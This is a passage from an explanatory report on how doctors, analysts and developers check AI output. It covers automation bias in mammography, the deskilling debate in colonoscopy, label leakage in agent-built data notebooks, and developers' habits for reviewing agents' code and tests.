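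Estimating bone age had seemed easy before the tool arrived. Radiologists compared a child's hand with standard images at one-year intervals, while the tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". In one case, a radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She tried to find out why they differed but had only the same X-ray and textbook to check, and she kept her estimate.

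Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to question a result if the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other rich evidence to examine. Time can't be the whole explanation, because the chest radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly. The quality of the tools might also matter. Published studies reported good results for all three tools, but the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes to check them against at this hospital. If most of the breast tool's marks were false alarms, the radiologists may have been right to ignore them.

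For the same reason, we don't know whether the chest radiologists' extra work improved their diagnoses. They felt more certain after it, and the researchers saw them change their minds, but they may have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

### How to question an unexplained result

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' habit "AI interrogation". The radiologists couldn't ask the tool for its reasons, so they looked in the scan for something that would account for the difference:

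1. They read the scan and reached a diagnosis of their own.
2. They opened the tool's result and compared the two.
3. They zoomed in on each unexpected mark, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and changed the contrast.
4. They checked whether the spot appeared on earlier scans and whether it had grown.
5. They accepted the mark, rejected it, or combined it with their own reading.

Ideally, a radiologist who rejects an AI reading can explain the tool's error. One radiologist recognised two marks as protruding parts of bones, which can look like nodules. He could be fairly confident that the tool was wrong because he could see what had probably misled it. The radiologist who estimated the boy's bone age never found such an explanation. Software that could highlight the parts of the X-ray that influenced the result already existed, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

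Questioning results takes time. If a tool puts two marks on each of 100 mammograms and a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each mark, that adds 100 minutes to readings that would otherwise take at most five hours. The hospital study found that all three tools added time, even in simple cases, though it didn't time the readings.

The habit also doesn't catch errors that the doctor and the tool both make, which was a weakness of comparing two chatbots too. One chest radiologist felt "very comfortable" reporting that a patient had no nodules if the tool hadn't found any either. That comfort is justified only to the extent that doctors and tools miss different nodules.

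### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

The breast radiologists in the hospital mostly ignored their tool. Radiologists in an experiment published in 2023 did nearly the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the participants believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to order a biopsy. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

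| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column effectively shows how often the radiologists corrected wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, did so more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence people but was surprised that they affected even the experts, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

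Anyone who accepted every suggestion in the second set would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% on such a set and the very experienced ones about 71%. So on these mammograms, even the very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the tool alone. They corrected some of its errors but also rejected about 18% of its correct suggestions.

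Radiologists in a clinic might miss more or fewer than half of a tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the experiment's AI was simulated and that the figures don't transfer directly to practice. The system was wrong in 30% of the later cases. A doctor who worked with such a poor tool for months would probably learn to distrust it, as the hospital's breast radiologists did. If the tool were wrong only once in 200 cases, she might be less alert than the people in the experiment.

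The published figures also compare readings with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings with and without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the drop would have occurred anyway. A wrong category isn't necessarily a missed cancer. Suggested categories that were too high swayed the inexperienced radiologists more than the experienced ones, and following those suggestions may lead to unnecessary tests.

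In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI raised a false alarm, for example over a harmless variation in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with the false alarms. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

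Expertise seems to have protected these readers much better than it did the mammography experts. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about the difference, but the task may also have mattered. A reader can inspect a marked blood vessel and recognise it as a normal variant, much as the chest radiologist recognised bone. A suggested BI-RADS category applies to the whole image, so it gives the reader less to examine. The aneurysm result concerns false alarms, so it doesn't show that experts would notice an aneurysm the AI had missed.

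### Where doctors did better with AI

Experiments that plant errors show how much harm a wrong suggestion can do, but to find out whether a tool does more harm than good, researchers have to let doctors work with the errors a real tool makes.

*Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022) compared radiologists' readings with and without AI and found that they detected cancer better with it. Their average score rose from 0.739 to 0.773 on the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used for language models, where 0.5 is guessing. One radiologist's score fell from 0.783 to 0.757, although that drop could easily be chance.

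Junior and senior radiologists also agreed more in their ratings when they used AI, but people who rely on the same tool will agree more even when it is wrong. The improvement in detecting cancer is better evidence that the tool helped, because the researchers checked the readings against biopsies and follow-up examinations.

Colonoscopy has been the subject of many more trials. In this examination, an endoscopist moves a camera through the patient's large intestine and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. Researchers commonly judge the result by the adenoma detection rate:

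**adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies**

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Results in ordinary clinics have been less consistent. A three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, Stanford, found detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the system.

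*Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* (2024), a randomised trial, also found no significant increase in the adenoma detection rate with AI. But experienced endoscopists found sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth, in 27% of patients when they used AI and 11% when they didn't. A trial that measured only the adenoma detection rate would not have shown this benefit.

### The drop in detection at four Polish clinics

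The trials usually compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use AI work when it is off. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the tool's introduction because the doctors were still getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

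The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. In an eye-tracking study that both critics and supporters of Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes travelled less across the screen when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI. It is plausible that a doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker searches less actively when there isn't one.

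The main objection is that something else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences would affect the detection rate in opposite directions. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.73 times their earlier level. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the figure was 0.69, a slightly larger drop.

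Zhou still thinks other differences between the patients probably affected the result. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. She also points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. If they hurried more that winter because the clinics were busier, they would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI, but if it was because they had got used to the AI, the shorter time would be part of the AI's effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

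It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy both before and after the AI's introduction. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they give no sign that doctors missed more of the most serious cases.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

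In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the lining of the intestine) of 5 mm or more.

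| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with AI. None of the other changes from the first phase were significant, so the trial found neither a lasting loss of skill nor a lasting gain. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced group's rate could have fallen as low as about 23% or risen as high as about 31%. A moderate loss is still possible, but a lasting drop as steep as the Polish one looks unlikely.

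The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, "deskilling" would be a misleading word for what happened in Poland, since the doctors would have changed how they searched without losing the ability to search well.

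The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected whether a doctor had stopped noticing them. The drop in the Polish study may have been mostly in small adenomas, since detection of advanced ones held steady.

Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors normally improve at this stage of their careers. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed, too few to say much about them individually.

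Other recent research also suggests that using AI doesn't cause a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones didn't change significantly. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues warn that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists.

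Research on colonoscopy gives only limited support to the "Catch-22" argument about newsrooms, that AI weakens the expertise people need to supervise it. One study found a marked drop in experts' performance within months, and later work hasn't shown that the drop lasts.

Even a temporary drop matters to a clinic that has AI in only some of its rooms. If AI raises detection by *g* percentage points where doctors have it and lowers it by *d* points where they don't, and *s* is the share of colonoscopies with AI, then

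**overall change = *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *d***

If the gain is 8 points, as in the 44 trials, and the loss is 6, as in Poland, the clinic would need to use AI in at least 43% of its colonoscopies to break even. The figures come from different doctors and patients, so a real clinic shouldn't expect exactly this result. But a clinic that buys one machine for four rooms could find fewer adenomas than before.

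A drop of this kind could also make AI look better in trials than it is, because doctors in the comparison group who had got used to AI might find less without it than they once did. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier trials, but Zhou notes that someone would have to examine how each trial was run to know whether this happened.

### Judging before seeing the AI's result

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's reading. The hospital's chest and breast radiologists had to work this way because regulators had approved their tools only as an aid to consult after an independent reading. In the mammography experiment, however, the radiologists could see the AI's suggestion when they gave their ratings.

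This order may partly explain why the radiologists in the experiment were swayed and the hospital's weren't, but we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from it. The hospital's breast radiologists had also seen years of false alarms, while the radiologists in the experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Judging first also has a weakness, because a doctor who has made up her mind may dismiss a correct suggestion, as the breast radiologists may sometimes have done. In one case, a colleague had recalled a patient for an area that their tool hadn't marked. After more images, another radiologist judged the area benign, which was consistent with the tool's result, although nobody knows the long-term outcome. If doctors don't seriously question their first reading after seeing the tool's result, the tool adds work without helping them.

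The doctor should write her first reading down, since it is easy to believe afterwards that one agreed with the tool all along. A written reading also lets the hospital measure what the tool changes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms without AI and then reassessed them with it. The researchers recorded which ratings changed and compared them with the ratings of experts. A hospital could do the same with cases whose outcome it knows. In an invented example with 100 scans, it might find this:

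| | Right after seeing the AI's result | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 80 | 4 |
| **Wrong at first** | 10 | 6 |

The AI helped the doctor correct ten errors and led her into four new ones, so her accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. Without the first readings, the hospital would see only the 90% and not the four errors the AI had caused. Those four scans would be the most useful to discuss with her, because they show what kind of wrong suggestion she tends to believe.

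At ten seconds a patient, recording the reading would take a breast radiologist with 100 patients only about 17 minutes a day. The bigger drawback is that she has to read every scan in full, so the hospital gives up most of the time it might have hoped to save. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who bought the tool to speed up the work may press doctors to skip the independent reading.

Explanations from the tool are another possible remedy. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) reports that they helped, but only four radiologists took part. The simulated system in the mammography experiment could display a heatmap, a colour overlay on the image, and many radiologists still followed its wrong suggestions. An explanation gives a doctor something to question, but it may also make a mistake look well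 founded. Dratsch recommends showing how confident the system is and making sure doctors feel accountable for their decisions, though his experiment tested neither measure.

An endoscopist can't easily judge the video before seeing the AI's reading, because the marker appears while she is still searching. She could practise regularly without AI, much as regulators have advised pilots to fly manually. The Polish clinics were already doing something close to this. After they introduced the tool, their doctors worked without it in 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies the researchers counted, or 47%. If AI did cause the drop, working without it nearly half the time wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

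## Analysts and developers supervising AI agents

An AI agent that analyses a company's data may take dozens of steps before it delivers a result. It drops rows, fills in missing values and picks a method. Any of these choices can change the result, so the person checking the work has to judge them too. A radiologist who doubts an AI tool's reading, by contrast, has a single result to check against the scan.

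Suppose an analyst asks an agent for the average salary at a company with 1,000 employees. The agent leaves out 200 part-time staff because their pay is in a different column, then correctly calculates that the other 800 earn $50,000 on average. If the part-timers earn an average of $20,000, the right answer is $44,000. If the analyst redid the calculation with the agent's cleaned-up table, she would get $50,000 again. To find the error, she would have to check which employees were in the table.

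A long run also gives errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an earlier mistake, a 50-step run will be error-free only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

### A prediction that proves nothing

Ma and colleagues recruited five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers, and gave them a task that a major American software company had used to assess applicants for data science jobs. All 20 used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes, while the original applicants had several days and no AI.

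Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, using data on how people spend their working week. The dataset doesn't record who left, as noted in the brief, so part of the task was to construct a substitute for this missing label (the outcome a model learns to predict).

When the researchers gave the agent nothing but the brief, it constructed the label from the same columns that it then used to make the predictions. This is label leakage. In the following invented example, the agent defines anyone with fewer than five hours of meetings a week as likely to leave, then predicts who is likely to leave from their meeting hours:

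| Employee | Meeting hours | Label made from the hours | Prediction from the hours | What really happened (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| B | 3 | leaves | leaves | left |
| C | 4 | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| D | 8 | stays | stays | left |
| E | 11 | stays | stays | stayed |
| F | 14 | stays | stays | stayed |

The prediction model only reproduces the five-hour rule. Its predictions match the label for all six employees, so the agent would report an accuracy of 100%, but they match what actually happened for only three, which is no better than chance.

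The usual test of a prediction model, trying it on people whose data it hasn't seen, wouldn't help here because the same rule would produce their labels too. It would be better to take the labels from later weeks than the data used for the predictions. Even then, the company wouldn't know whether the model predicts departures until it tested the model on records of real departures.

Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) with a trained prediction model. Eleven of these notebooks had label leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed in their answers afterwards that they had spotted or avoided the problem.

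A person who knew about label leakage could have found it by listing the columns that define the label and the columns used to make the predictions, then looking for overlap. The suspiciously high accuracy was another clue, but a person could also mistake it for success.

Asking an AI tool to check the work didn't help. One participant had several agents criticise one another, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements, but both handed in complete notebooks with the flaw still in them. The OpenAI model that the researchers used to suggest grades for the notebooks also sometimes failed to recognise the flaw. They had to correct 15 of its 160 scores as a result, mostly those for avoiding leakage.

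### Finishing the task and understanding it

The researchers graded each notebook for completeness, meaning whether it contained everything the brief asked for, and for validity, meaning whether the analysis was sound. They also asked participants to explain what they had built. Participants who pasted the whole brief into the agent got much further than those who explored the data first and divided the task into parts:

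| | Pasted the brief | Explored and divided the task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 (3 experts) | 5 (4 experts) |
| Average completeness | 82% | 18% |
| Average validity | 51% | 65% |

Ma and colleagues counted eight participants as experts, based on their self-rated data science experience. They were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. Experts more often told the agent which method to use and questioned its assumptions, while novices more often let it decide and then skimmed the result. Like TV2's intern, who didn't recognise a loaded phrase about the wealth tax, the novices didn't know their subject well enough to judge.

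Experts averaged 51% for understanding their own notebooks, and novices averaged 22%. Two designers handed in notebooks with everything the brief required but scored zero for understanding. Three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of them, a senior data scientist, gave the work to three more agents, didn't look at what they were doing, and ran out of time before he could review the result. Three experts and five novices couldn't correctly say whether the dataset recorded who had left, although this was in the brief.

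The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood it least. The 30-minute limit probably explains much of this trade-off, since exploring the data left less time for building. The careful participants might have finished too if they had been given several days, as job applicants were. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off, because participants didn't lose points for failing to explain parts they hadn't built.

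Ma and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating". They studied 20 people from one company doing one task with one agent, and validity differed only slightly between experts and novices (59% and 50%). The leakage result is more solid, at least for this task, because the same flaw appeared in notebooks by people who had worked very differently.

### What trust did and didn't predict

Before the task, participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating work to it. Those who trusted it more were afterwards more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53). Their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so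 the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

People who distrusted the agent still missed its errors if they lacked the knowledge to spot them. The designer who was least comfortable delegating read the agent's output and said that she couldn't really pick out any issues but would keep reading. Her notebook scored 38% for validity, and she rated her confidence as low as possible.

People's reports of their own involvement are also a poor guide to what they do. Participants rated how much human involvement their usual work with AI agents needs, and the researchers rated how involved each participant was in the session. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than their own ratings indicated, and none were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap, but the result is still a reason to be careful with surveys such as the one by Lee and colleagues, in which people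 describe how they check AI.

### Errors that people miss when they only read

After the main task, participants put the AI away. They had to improve a flawed plan and criticise a flawed notebook from another analysis, which looked at who was using Microsoft's Copilot and how that related to their meetings and email. The researchers had planted eight errors:

| Planted error | Participants who found it (of 20) |
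|---|---|
| The analysis of who uses Copilot leaves out everyone who doesn't | 14 |
| It relies on a single measure of use | 12 |
| It compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| It uses an unsuitable chart for its audience | 8 |
| It treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| The scale of a chart makes tiny differences look large | 3 |
| The code doesn't do what the text claims | 0 |
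| The text never mentions that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

Participants caught 34% of the errors overall. They could find the first five errors by reading the plan or the notebook, but to find the last three, they had to compare one part of the notebook with another. In one of those three, the correlations were about −0.005, which means no relationship, but the text only explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant.

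The first five errors appeared in both documents, so participants had two chances to find them. In the notebook alone, they found 28% of those five and 5% of the other three. The gap is large for such a small study, and it matches the experience of the designer who kept reading. People who read an agent's work from top to bottom, without comparing the text with the code and the numbers, will miss many of its errors.

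### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more practice with agents than most professions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Much of the work these developers described took place before the agent wrote any code:

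| Stage | What developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Wrote standing instructions, listed what the agent must never delete | Knowing how the agent worked, or even which model it ran on |
| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, divided the task into small parts | Deciding how much detail the agent needed |
| During the run | Usually nothing, or a glance at the agent's log | Getting an agent back on track |
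| After the run | Read the changes, ran tests, tried out the program | Understanding code they hadn't written |

The developers planned carefully, partly to make the later review easier. If an agent changes one small function, a developer knows what input and output to expect. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and contradict it hours later in another.

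Few of the analysts and developers watched the agent work. Most of the tasks they gave it were short, so it was quicker to wait for the result. Some took an unusually long run as a warning sign. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things he hadn't asked for. Correcting the agent mid-run often failed. Another developer would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

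The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after the run. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while finding her way through code she hadn't written. Every correction by the agent also meant another review, because the agent might have changed something else too. If an agent writes 500 lines and the developer asks for three corrections, rereading everything each time means reading 2,000 lines in total. Software that highlights the changes reduces the reading, but a change in one place can still break something in another.

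How closely developers checked an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer who worked on a larger shared system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

### Four rules of thumb

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers had adopted shortcuts to cope with the amount of code. One was to read the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading but fails when the agent departs from the plan. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer for the user, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out.

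Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was right. A third was to skim the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, which catches a missing file but not an error that looks normal.

The fourth was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit" to him. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed. Dagbladet's quiz maker did much the same with two chatbots. In both cases, there is a risk that the two systems make the same mistake.

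Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for small tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. But the study relies on interviews, so we don't know how many errors developers miss by taking these shortcuts. The fourth habit is the hardest to defend, because developers check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

### Choosing tasks by whether the result can be checked

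Some developers with much less experience described the opposite rule. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil for *Verification-Conditioned Use*. Their decision to use AI depended most on whether they could check the result, and less on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One of them said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

| Tasks they gave to AI | Tasks they kept |
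|---|---|
| Page layout | Decisions about the structure of a system |
| Simple operations on stored data | Business rules |
| Looking up the wording of a command | Work spread over several code collections |
| Writing automated tests | Setting up servers and logs |
| Explaining and tidying existing code | Anything faster to do by hand |

The tasks on the left mostly have a standard solution, so a junior developer can see whether the AI got it right. But business rules depend on what a particular client wants. One participant let AI write a rule he didn't know well for a financial project. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse the operations. Another participant used AI to add Google Maps to a program without knowing how this worked, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed it.

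This is a sensible way to choose tasks, but the interviews can't show how consistently people follow it. The novices Ma and colleagues observed let the agent do more than they had said they would. The Brazilian participants also mentioned using AI for languages they hadn't mastered and for external libraries (ready-made code) they didn't think worth studying, which doesn't fit the rule well.

Being able to check a task is different from knowing how to do it. A developer who can't write the code for a web page can still see that a button is in the wrong place. But in the study by Ma and colleagues, four of the eight experts didn't notice label leakage in the notebooks they handed in. A more precise rule would be for developers to give an agent a task only if they can name the check that would expose a mistake and have time to do it.

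The rule could also become harder to follow as careers progress. Bastos and Ribeiro argue that junior developers learn to judge code largely by writing it, which they now partly leave to AI. This is the same "Catch-22" as in the Norwegian newsrooms, and it is again a prediction based on interviews. Several participants tried to prevent it by doing some tasks by hand.

### What a passed test proves

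An automated test runs a program with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Tests are especially useful with agents because a developer can run hundreds of them after every change. She can quickly see whether the change broke something that used to work, instead of reading 2,000 lines of code.

A test checks only the cases somebody thought of. For an experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had people use an agent to write a program that keeps a running total of a member's charges. The agent's version contained a planted defect, which was that it ignored refunds. With invented amounts, three tests might look like this:

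| Charges | Right total | Program's total | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 | passes |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 | passes |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 | fails |

If a developer ran only the first two tests, the program would pass both and still overcharge every customer who gets a refund. She can't test every case. A program whose behaviour depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, and ten tests would cover at most 1% of them. She has to think about which cases are most likely to go wrong, which requires understanding what the program is for.

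The junior developers in Brazil often had AI write the tests. This saves time, but an agent that has misread the refund rule may also write the third test to expect $50, and the wrong program will pass. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues said he could ignore the code entirely if the tests were good enough and people reviewed them and took full responsibility for them. He would still have to check that the tests covered everything the client wanted, which is where the Brazilian team's financial project went wrong.

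A mistake can even help a notebook pass a test. Notebooks with label leakage would have passed a test requiring accuracy above 80% because the leakage inflated their accuracy.

People often correct problems in AI output that a test couldn't detect. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed 172 cases in which first-year software students reported intervening after finding fault with an AI answer. In 74% of them, the answer didn't suit the project, for instance because it was too general or too complicated. Only 17% involved something incorrect. The course mostly covered design and requirements, so the share of incorrect answers might be higher in a programming course.

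### When people stop looking closely

Dissanayake and colleagues studied whether people check code further when its tests pass. Each of the 36 participants used an agent for six short programming tasks in Python. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, it had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

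Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in ways that don't fit this sequence. Few people did nothing, and the biggest losses came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

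In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects.

Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so people may not learn to catch agents' errors just by working with them a lot.

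A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The result fits what people told them in earlier interviews. One said he checked an AI tool's work until he knew it was doing a good job, then left it alone. It also fits the "falling asleep at the wheel" that Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspected among their consultants.

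Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs had done. Their checks led them to the defect more often, although they didn't check more frequently. One participant said the feedback had made him suspect a trap. Practice with the tasks may have helped too. Developers rarely get such feedback at work because a defect may not surface for months, but a team could plant a few errors and show people afterwards which ones they missed.

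The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and some participants said they had put in less effort because nothing was at stake. They might look more closely at code that handles real customers' money, but they would also have much more of it to read.

### Checking the plan, the steps or the result

Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to build the model that predicts which employees will leave. An analyst could read its plan beforehand, go through every step, or look only at the finished notebook. The times below are invented:

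| What she checks | Time | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 5 minutes | A misunderstood goal, a label made from the wrong columns | Code that departs from the plan, surprises in the data |
| Each step | 60 minutes | Dropped rows, code that doesn't match its description | A small error in a long list, a step that is missing |
| Only the result | 10 minutes | Missing parts, impossible figures | Choices that leave no trace in the result |

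Checking the plan is the easiest way to prevent label leakage, if the plan specifies how the agent will define the label. An error in the plan is also easy to correct, because the agent hasn't built anything on it yet. But an analyst can't tell from the plan that the agent later left out the part-time staff.

People get lost in long records of an agent's work, even though checking every step should find the most errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with large consequences when they had to read a detailed list of an agent's steps. The researchers then tried a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

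People often start with the result and look at the steps only if something seems wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, participants usually compared the final screen with what they expected and, if it didn't match, went back to the beginning to find the faulty step. Some missed that step because the agent had carried on and they assumed it would correct itself later. An analyst who works this way might never look at the steps when there is label leakage, because the leakage makes the result look excellent.

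*From Review to Reuse* (2026) asked participants to judge whether an agent had done a task correctly. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 cases, and those who also looked at a diagram of the agent's steps were right in 4 of 8. Those who also compared different sources, for example by checking the output against the original instructions or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23. The numbers are small, and the people who made these comparisons may have been more careful in other ways. But finding the planted errors that all 20 participants in Ma and colleagues' study missed also required comparing sources.

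The analyst can combine the three by reading the plan for definitions, then opening only the steps that removed data or created the label, and finally recalculating one or two figures from the original dataset. If the plan takes five minutes to read, each of five such steps takes three, and the recalculation takes ten, she needs 30 minutes, half the time it would take to go through all 60 steps.

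She still has to know which steps matter, and an agent could help by stopping to ask. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent looks for unclear points with serious consequences before it carries out a plan, and asks the user about them. It reviews its work again before it reports, for instance after ten tool uses or five minutes of work. In the attrition task, such an agent might ask how to define "likely to leave" when no column records departures. A novice may not know the answer, but she would at least learn that someone has to choose a definition.
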